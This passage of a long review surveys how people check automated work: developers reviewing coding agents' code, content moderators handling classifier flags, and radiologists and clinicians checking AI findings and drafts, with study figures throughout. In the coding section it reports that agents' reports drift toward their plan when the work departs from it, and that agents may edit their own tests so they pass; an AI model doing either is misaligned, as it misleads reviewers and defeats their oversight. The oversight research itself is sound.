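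Few developers practised *real-time monitoring*, or watching the agent as it works. Those who did usually only glanced at its log and relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

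The developers talked most about *post hoc review*, checking the finished code. Not having written the code made this harder. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting, and another spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. Each correction could also alter other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment that found a similar problem. Coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent.

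Developers reviewed code more or less carefully depending on its purpose. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Four shortcuts

The developers had more code than they could comfortably read, so they used shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, all for reviewing finished work.

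Many developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents' work departs from the plan, their reports drift towards the plan. This suggests that developers who don't check the code may miss the departures. Comparing the plan with the finished code would avoid relying on the agent's report.

They also treated passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. One said he would rather read test results than the code, since a failed test showed him where to look. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the required checks. Agents may also modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out, and a pass may then mean only that the test has changed.

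As another shortcut, developers skimmed the names and inputs of functions, summaries of the changes, or a diagram the agent had drawn of its own code. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it would probably not reveal a misplaced "equal to".

Finally, developers trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. As with human raters, agreement is weaker evidence if the agents make the same errors, which they may do if they learned from similar data.

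The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can examine. The interviews support the claim that developers use the shortcuts for practical reasons, but they cannot show how many errors the developers missed. The researchers and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers who now give agents longer tasks may have had to change their habits since then.

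*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission each time, but also interrupted it more often. Approving an agent's actions is a different task from reviewing its code, and researchers know little about whether people who are careful at one are careful at the other.

### Does a label change the review?

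Many companies tell their programmers to take extra care with code from a language model. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to test whether programmers review code more carefully when a label says a model wrote it. They gave 32 software engineers from 20 organisations four short Python files each to review. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. In two of each participant's files, the researchers labelled certain passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They varied which files were labelled, so some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

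Engineers looked at labelled passages for longer. The statistical model estimates total fixation time, and the label's coefficient was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent credible interval 0.09 to 0.56). Since

e^0.33 ≈ 1.39,

this corresponds to about 39 per cent more time, although the effect varied between passages. It was negligible for very short ones. For a 25-line passage, engineers spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60 per cent. The starting point was therefore only about 25 seconds, or roughly a second per line.

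The label did not change the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest scanning, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the engineers spent more time but were no more thorough. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the data, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, and a second reading may well be more thorough. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many each person found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time was useful.

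The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and fourteen engineers used that prompt in their review. Some treated it as a set of requirements and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first, as an explanation. The extra time may therefore come as much from having a prompt to read and compare with the code as from suspicion of AI.

Twenty of the engineers said the label had not changed their approach. The other twelve looked for different things, depending on what they expected a model to get wrong. A test manager trusted AI to get the logic right and concentrated on the quality of the code. A developer with two years' experience concentrated on the logic instead, because he thought a model's logical errors were more likely to get past the tests. Two reviewers given the same instruction to be careful could therefore leave different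 parts unchecked.

Other labels can influence reviewers without their noticing. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six repairs to a Java program, each marked as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or junior developer. The students looked more closely at high-priority repairs and rated their quality higher, although the researchers had controlled for quality, but they were no more likely to accept those repairs. The developer's stated seniority changed where the students looked but not how well they performed. The students did not report that either label had influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson described this kind of gap between behaviour and explanation. The findings call for some caution because parts of the paper's text and one figure describe a different experiment involving an AI coding assistant.

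### The effort of checking

Checking takes effort even when an AI makes the whole job faster. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared working unaided with three ways of getting help from the same model. Participants with AI help finished sooner, produced more correct code and reported less workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, and the researchers wanted to know how much of that increase came from verifying the AI's work.

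The researchers measured verification load by combining failed runs, the time before the code first ran, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. This measure accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue. The researchers did not assign people a set amount of checking, so a difficult task could have increased verification load as well as stress and fatigue. The sessions were also short compared with a working week.

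This measure counts pauses as a sign of burden, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* paused more when they caught a silent defect. A company that tried to reduce fatigue by removing pauses might also remove some of the thinking that helps reviewers find errors. It would do better to reduce failed runs and needless switching first.

People may also misjudge how much effort they are spending. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs with or without an AI chatbot. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Responses slow down as reading takes more attention. With the chatbot, they were 11.2 per cent slower on average, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing. They were still 6.9 per cent slower during a quiz afterwards,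 which students took without the chatbot.

Neither the students' own ratings of their workload nor their quiz scores (3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without) differed significantly. White and colleagues conclude that students did not notice the extra effort. But the students filled in the questionnaires after the quiz, so they may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading. Part of the extra load may also have come from using a second screen rather than judging what the AI said.

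Most students used the chatbot's explanation as a guide and checked it against the code. About a quarter mostly read the explanation instead, and one of them admitted to having "missed a lot of vital information" as a result. The students who accepted explanations most readily tended to do so because the code seemed simple, but code with a silent defect can also seem simple.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop asking people to review agents' code. It argues that reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, while real scrutiny takes too much time. As agents write faster, the queue grows and reviewers have even less time for each change. Volume is a real problem. One developer cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* went from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. At one second per line, just looking at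 20,000 lines would take more than five and a half hours.

The experiments partly support the charge of rubber-stamping. Most reviewers tried to check the code, but most of them still missed the silent defects. They did much better in the second round, which suggests that the way people review can be improved. Handing the review to another agent would save time, but someone must still decide what the program should do. If people do this by approving tests or assertions, they will be making the kind of judgement that Kaufman and Murali's programmers often got wrong.

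The case study describes a compromise for a project with too much code to read in full. People supervised agents that managed other agents. Each error confirmed in review became a new automatic test, and the lessons went into a rulebook for later work. This keeps a known mistake from returning unnoticed, but a person or an agent still has to find it the first time.

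## Content moderators deciding in seconds

Social media companies had more material than people could read long before programmers did, and they left most of the sorting to software. A post joins a moderator's queue when a user reports it or when a classifier, a program that assigns posts to categories such as spam or hate speech, flags it. The moderator leaves the post up, removes it or limits it, for instance by ranking it lower so that fewer people see it. Moderators are therefore often checking a machine's flag. Mihalache and Szostak (2025) write in *Wellbeing-Centered UX* that software increasingly settles the simple cases by itself. People are left with posts that break no rule outright but may still do harm.

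Platforms outsource much of this work, as Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn note in *Inside content moderation* (2025). For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India and watched some of them work over screen-share. The sample is small, but moderators usually work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes how hard it was to gain access and secure interviews during fieldwork on the same industry in India.

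### Nineteen seconds an item

The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a summary of the research from Chatterjee's university. That leaves

8 × 3,600 / 1,500 = 19.2 seconds

for each item, or 16.8 seconds if the moderator takes an hour of breaks. In that time the moderator has to open the item, read or watch it, recall the relevant rule and carry out the decision. Many of the posts came from other parts of the world, including South America, Europe and the Middle East, so the moderator might not know the slang or the politics behind them.

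*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' article for The Conversation, reports that platforms also expected at least 95 per cent accuracy. A moderator who reviewed 1,500 items a day could make 75 wrong decisions and still meet that target. A moderator who agreed with every flag would also meet it if 95 per cent of the flags were right. An accuracy target can therefore fail to reveal rubber-stamping when the classifier is good, which is also when its rare mistakes are hardest to notice.

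Chatterjee and colleagues analyse the moderators' decisions as sensemaking, the process by which people turn an ambiguous situation into an account that is plausible enough to act on. They identify four processes that together produce a verdict:

- *Pattern identification* is matching an item to a familiar kind of violation, much as a fire commander recognises a typical fire.
- *Subjective perception* is the moderator's own sense of what is harmful or harmless.
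- *Shared knowledge* is what moderators learn from one another and from supervisors about applying the rules.
- *Process optimisation* is finding ways to get through the queue faster.

The researchers conclude that decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". A moderator needs an acceptable reason for each verdict but has little chance to check that similar posts get similar treatment. Skilled moderators also apply what they have worked out to later decisions. This saves time, but it could also turn an early misreading of a rule into a habit.

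### Four steps to limit a post, two to remove it

A 28-year-old audio moderator told the researchers that she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". They saw on her screen that de-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped the items flagged for de-ranking, so content such as impersonations often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with it.

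Extra steps can also make moderation harsher. The University of Queensland reports that on some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove problematic content because de-ranking it took longer. The same awkward menu can therefore lead moderators to leave one post untouched and delete another when they should have limited both.

If each step takes two seconds, de-ranking a post takes four seconds longer than removing it, about a fifth of the time available for an item. A moderator who de-ranks 100 posts in a shift would spend 400 seconds more than if they had removed them, enough time to review about 21 more items.

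A record of the verdicts would not show that moderators had removed certain posts partly to save two clicks. If a platform trained its next classifier on those verdicts, the classifier would learn to classify such posts as deserving removal.

The moderator's explanation is more convincing than most accounts people give of their own reasons, because the researchers could count the steps and watch her avoid the longer route. However, they had no comparison group using a menu with the same number of steps for each verdict. The study is good evidence that extra clicks affect verdicts, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

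### Highlighted words and shrinking rulebooks

Another moderator worked on profiles in which software had highlighted suspect words. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering their context. Her supervisor had told her to make sure none of the highlighted words remained. She may have trusted the software, which would be automation bias, or she may have known that it was sometimes wrong and followed orders.

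The distinction affects the remedy, because training moderators to question the software would do little to help someone whose supervisor expects every yellow word to be removed. Chatterjee and colleagues found more generally that moderators often followed such cues mechanically when time was short. The tools also made independent judgement harder by often separating an item from the conversation around it. A moderator trying to tell whether an insult was a joke between friends might not have been able to see the friend's reply.

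Moderators also reduced long guidelines to short lists of dos and don'ts, made up of violations that were easy to remember and hard to dispute. Such a list is a sensible response to long, constantly changing rules, but it tends to leave out exceptions. For example, a policy might ban a slur except when someone quotes it to report abuse. A moderator who remembers only "remove slurs" would remove the victim's complaint as well as the abuse. Moderators may also fail to update their memorised lists when the policy changes.

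Job insecurity gave moderators another reason to decide quickly. In one freelance work group, people who could not complete their targets were told in a message that they could leave. Many of the moderators were recent graduates with low pay, little training and few alternatives. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, argues that using software to direct and monitor content moderators (algorithmic management) makes their jobs even more precarious.

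### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion website, is a useful comparison because volunteers with no quota run its communities, known as subreddits. Their moderation queue collects posts and comments that users have reported or that filters have caught. One filter, AutoModerator, follows rules that each community writes, such as a list of banned words.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about how they used the queue. Of the 106 who used it, 56 worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items to catch ongoing arguments, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Some began with filtered posts to quickly release any that the software had held by mistake. Others put users' reports first because they thought these were more likely to reflect real trouble.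 One moderator looked for clusters of reports, comparing them to smoke alarms that together suggest a bigger fire.

A few volunteers cleared the obvious items before the difficult ones. Paid moderators in India also took quick items first, but a volunteer with no target to meet has more freedom to go back to the harder ones.

More than 84 per cent of the volunteers left the queue at least sometimes to look for context. Most often they wanted the surrounding conversation, which could show whether a remark was sarcastic or part of a growing argument. They also looked at the user's history to tell a single lapse from persistent trolling, though they disagreed about whether behaviour in other communities should count. Some checked earlier moderation decisions, and 58 per cent consulted other moderators. One volunteer who ran a community about books searched the web to check whether a cover belonged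 to a real book.

Reddit had already added panels showing part of the conversation and the user's history to the newer version of the queue, but moderators who used that version still left it to find the same information. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest that these moderators may not know about the panels, may not trust them, or may do their more careful reviewing elsewhere.

Some volunteers skipped items they were unsure about and left them for a colleague. One explained, "Better to wait than to act too fast and regret it." In a log, these skips would look the same as when the Indian moderator skipped a post because it needed four clicks.

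Volunteers have trouble with their tools too. An item disappears from the queue after a single action, so a moderator who wants to delete a comment, lock the discussion and ban the user has to find it again. Nearly three-quarters had at some point found themselves working on the same item as another moderator.

Volunteers sometimes decide quickly too. One said that the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear. Clearing 150 items in ten minutes would mean spending four seconds on each, far less than the 19 seconds available in India. This is one person's rough estimate, and the items may have been easy, but it shows that people can choose to decide very quickly without a quota. The survey relies on moderators' own descriptions of their habits, and the researchers warn that some may have described what they think they ought to do.

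### When people overrule the filter

Moderation logs record what volunteers did, independently of how they describe it. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million actions taken up to November 2022 in 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions was part of a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions.

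In 87 per cent of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. Most of these were removals that the person reversed. AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". It removed another because the writer, a European, had jokingly called himself a "europoor". The 87 per cent figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that disputes involving a bot account for only 46 per cent of the actions in disputed cases. Both figures could be right only if disputes between people involved many more actions each than disputes involving a bot.

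The researchers also estimated how much a comment's text revealed about the final verdict. They trained a language model to predict verdicts and calculated

PVI = log₂ p(verdict | text) − log₂ p(verdict).

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is positive when a model assigns the moderators' actual verdict a higher probability with the comment's text than without it. If the probability of removal is 50 per cent without the text and 80 per cent with it, and moderators did remove the comment, the PVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68.

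Comments where a person overruled a bot scored higher than those that people had handled without dispute. This suggests that anyone who reads the whole comment can easily recognise many of the filter's mistakes. The moderator deleting yellow words in India may have needed only a few more seconds, and permission to use them, to recognise such mistakes.

Scores were lower for comments on which people disagreed. The best of the six language models the researchers tested scored about 0.51 on these comments, where guessing would give about 0.5, and 0.61 on undisputed decisions. The researchers gave the models the comment and the community's rules but not the conversation. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to guess at the meaning of a joke if the earlier comments that set it up were missing.

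In political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" even when the writers were describing themselves, and volunteer moderators rarely reversed these mistaken removals. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether the moderators agreed with the filter or never looked at the removed comments.

When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But the gap is small in a role that people often hold for years, and longer-serving moderators may simply feel freer to overrule others.

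### Response times in an experiment

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content Moderation Dilemmas*, analysed the response times of 1,854 American adults to find out what slows a decision down. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented posts, along with a policy based on the one used by X, formerly Twitter, and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break the policy. The posts varied at random in their slurs, swearing, topic, number of likes and replies, and the apparent race and gender of the user.

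Davidson measured the time until a person's first click and removed extreme values. The median was 11.4 seconds per pair and the mean 15.3. The analysis adjusted for each person's usual pace and for practice over the 15 pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 31 per cent longer. They took 69 per cent longer when neither post had a slur than when one had a racist slur and the other had none.

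These results fit a strategy of deciding by the most offensive word and considering other features only if the words do not settle the matter. Because Davidson assigned the slurs at random, the experiment is good evidence that similar posts cause slower decisions. It is weaker evidence for the strategy, because a click does not show what a person considered. People may have looked at the same features and hesitated for longer when the posts were similar. The direct evidence that other features mattered more in close cases came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Topic, likes and replies appeared more often in summaries of its reasoning when the slurs were the same.

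The times also complicate the argument about quotas. The online participants had no shift target and took an average of 15 seconds to compare two posts, while the Indian moderators had 19 seconds for one item. Nineteen seconds may be enough for a short post when everything relevant is on the screen. But online participants have their own reasons to hurry, and the experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether slower decisions were better.

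A moderator could also give hard items more time by spending less on easy ones. If half the items were hard and took 31 per cent longer, the moderator could spend about 17 seconds on each easy item and 22 on each hard one without missing the target. But a minute spent reading the conversation around a post for context would use up the time for three items.

### Habits, quotas and tools

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that moderation is as much a labour issue as a policy one. Their best evidence is how closely the shortcuts follow the pressures of the job. Moderators avoided the action that took more steps, deleted the words a supervisor wanted gone and left the items that would slow them down. Volunteers on Reddit, who have no targets, regularly went looking for context and often reversed the filter's decisions. The comparison has limits, because volunteers know their communities, help write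 the rules and can stop when they are tired.

Other findings suggest that moderators would still take some shortcuts under better working conditions. Some volunteers also take easy items first, leave doubtful ones to others and accept a crude filter's removals. The participants in Davidson's experiment decided faster when one slur was clearly worse, although they had no quota. Working conditions also don't fully explain how moderators decide. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, emphasise the discretion that moderators at leading Chinese platforms use to balance conflicting demands.

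The two explanations are compatible. People tend to rely on a quick cue under any conditions, and a quota gives them more reason to. Working conditions seem the stronger explanation for the errors in India, because the moderators could say what they would lose by checking further and in one case had instructions not to.

To separate the causes, researchers could give half the moderators in an experiment a menu in which de-ranking takes two steps, like removal. They could also cut the target from 1,500 items to 1,000 for half of the moderators using each menu, which would allow nearly 29 seconds per item. If clicks are the main problem, de-ranking should become more common with the new menu even at the old target. If time is the problem, de-ranking should become more common at the lower target with either menu. If neither change has much effect, habit or the rules would become more likely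 explanations.

Tools can change how fast moderators work. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) timed 25 Snapchat moderators on 2,400 posts and found that structured explanations made them faster. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that protects moderators by hiding the target of a hateful comment or softening its wording. Accuracy did not change significantly, but some versions took longer to use. Neither study shows that moderators would spend any time saved thinking about difficult posts, since a company could raise the quota.

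Chatterjee and colleagues recommend giving every enforcement action a standard number of steps, sorting the queue by type of violation and keeping a searchable rulebook within easy reach. Another approach is to send hard cases to a panel. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find such cases by predicting which Reddit cases moderators would disagree about. Moderators who thought aloud while using it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, which is encouraging but does not establish that their decisions were better.

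Davidson suggests using the length of an AI model's reasoning as a sign of difficulty. The six models he tested wrote 51 to 306 per cent more when the two posts had the same slur. The length of their reasoning correlated only weakly with the time one person took over one pair (0.15 to 0.19), but strongly with the average time for each combination of slurs (0.85 to 0.93). A platform could therefore use it more reliably to identify kinds of post that need more time than to pick out individual posts.

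Some companies are reducing the human part of the job instead. In June 2026, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* cited a Financial Times report that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wanted AI to take over more than 90 per cent of review work for certain formats by the end of the year. In November, Meta said that its newer systems found 10 per cent more violations than people did and made 13 per cent fewer mistakes when enforcing against them. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up.

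Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on the posts that need context. If the people in Meta's comparison were working at the pace of the moderators in India, the company has shown only that its systems make fewer mistakes than people in a hurry. As software takes over the obvious cases, the remaining moderators will see a larger share of difficult ones. A target that allows 19 seconds per item may work when most items are obvious, but much less well when few are.

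## Doctors checking AI findings, and the search for rare errors

Radiologists have far more training than most content moderators, but a machine's wrong suggestion can mislead them too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Every image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers controlled which suggestions were right.

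The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The system's suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of its suggestions for the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
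|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

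The gap is strong evidence of automation bias, but the exact size of the bias is uncertain. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with how radiologists perform without AI, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to read anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same care.

### When the software misses a cancer

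Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, included the missing comparison between judgements made with and without AI. Ten specialists from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The tool failed to mark 14 cancers. The median share of these that the specialists caught fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

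More surprisingly, the specialists did better with the tool even on its false alarms. In the 14 cases where it marked something suspicious in a healthy woman, they cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case. Six of the ten specialists marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the tool, even though it highlighted three places. It gave two of these places a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and the third a score of 10. The low scores may have reassured specialists who would otherwise have worried.

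In cases where the tool had missed a cancer, an eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 when the specialists worked unaided. This 6 per cent drop seems too small to explain so many extra misses. The specialists may have looked at much the same places but found them less suspicious. However, the rate is an average for the whole case, so it cannot show whether anyone looked at the cancer itself.

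AI can also change where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This more efficient search works well when the software marks the right areas, but a cancer that the software misses is in the tissue radiologists now spend less time examining.

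Experience seems to protect people better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for bulges in the arteries. When the software marked a bulge that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 7 times out of 30, down from 19 without the software. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way. Experts can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but they have nothing to examine when the software misses something, which could be why the veterans in the study by Taib and colleagues still missed so many cancers.

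Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also help. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten trainee radiologists rate breast images on their own. Four weeks later the trainees saw their ratings again beside the AI's output, and changed the category in only 9.7 per cent of 2,230 readings. The share of suspicious cases they identified, judged against two experts' consensus, rose from 72.0 to 82.3 per cent. But no group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice.

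### The Swedish screening trial

Results from routine screening look much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, software determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

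Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set 20 per cent as the largest acceptable increase, and the top of the interval, an 18 per cent increase, is just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

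*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main analyses. Reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. None of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial is compatible with the two mammogram experiments because they answer different questions. The experiments used an unusually large share of wrong suggestions to see what radiologists would do with them. The trial measured the result of whatever mix of right and wrong outputs the software produced. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, then

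accuracy with AI = (1 − w) × accuracy when AI is right + w × accuracy when AI is wrong.

Based on the inexperienced radiologists' figures, accuracy would be about 62 per cent if 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and about 77 per cent if 5 per cent were. Suppose the same radiologists would score 70 per cent alone. AI would then improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about one suggestion in six was wrong. A screening programme can therefore benefit from software even if its radiologists usually accept the software's mistakes.

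The trial is much stronger evidence about patients, but it tested a whole way of organising screening, so it cannot show how individual radiologists responded to a wrong mark. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or less rigorous studies. Doctors can also underuse AI. He reviews a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

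### What clinicians change in drafted notes

Clinicians increasingly check AI-written text as well as images. Ambient AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 encounters at a Californian medical centre. The 73 clinicians made 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions.

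Most of the edits concerned clinical facts. Of the 713 edited passages, which could each fall into several categories, 40.0 per cent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3 per cent symptoms, 27.3 per cent medication and 25.9 per cent diagnoses. Only 11.6 per cent involved terminology and 7.2 per cent style. Clinicians corrected drug names and changed a hospital admission to an emergency visit. They also made claims less certain, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Specialists added details missing from the drafts, such as which finger a hand surgeon had examined.

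These edits show what clinicians noticed. An error that nobody noticed stays in the final note and looks like any other unedited sentence. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so they cannot say how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. They also had no recordings of the consultations and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. A clinician who added "likely" might have been making a correction, following a habit or taking a legal precaution, and the text does not show which.

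In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified about 70 per cent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had come across errors verified more. The survey can't show whether clinicians skipped the other 30 per cent out of complacency or because they sensibly concentrated on the passages where mistakes were most likely.

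### Are omissions harder to see?

AI-drafted clinical notes omit information more often than they invent it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians found accidental omissions in 18 per cent of 356 draft notes and hallucinations, or invented content, in 11.5 per cent. Most were minor, but about 2 per cent of notes had an omission that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, and 2.5 per cent had a hallucination that severe.

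O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, explain why omissions may be particularly hard to catch. A reviewer can correct a false statement on the page, but nothing on the page points to an omission, such as the schedule missing from the lawyer's contract summary. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University quoted by The Hospitalist, says that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide what is missing. An ambient tool also cannot record what nobody says aloud, such as a swelling the doctor feels but does not mention.

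Clinicians who were at the consultation can check the note against their memory, but colleagues who read it later depend on the first reviewer having noticed anything missing.

The evidence that people catch fewer omissions than false statements is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gathers published results. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8 per cent of the words missing from text, an easier task because a sentence with a missing word often reads oddly. Neither figure shows that false statements are easier to catch. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each.

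### Eighteen messages to patients

Biro and colleagues ran that experiment in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

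PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in AI drafts. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent of doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a doctor checked what mattered.

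Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent considered them safe. The explanations for the misses come from the researchers, not the doctors. According to Medical Economics, the researchers suggest automation bias, fatigue, and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI has offered a plausible one. Interviews about specific replies could show whether a doctor never thought of ketoacidosis or thought of it but deferred to the draft. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it is unclear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided.

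Doctors at work can ignore an AI draft, and many do. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies at a Dutch hospital in 2024. Clinicians started from the AI draft 58 per cent of the time but often deleted nearly all of it, so only about a quarter of replies included a substantial part of it. Those who kept more of a draft finished in a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page. They spent less time typing but more time reading before they began. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, reviewed 23 studies and also found limited use in real clinics. These figures show that clinicians are willing to reject drafts, but not whether they reject the right ones.

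### When errors are rare

More than a fifth of the drafts in Biro's experiment contained an error. Serious errors should be much less common in everyday use, which makes those that do occur harder to catch.

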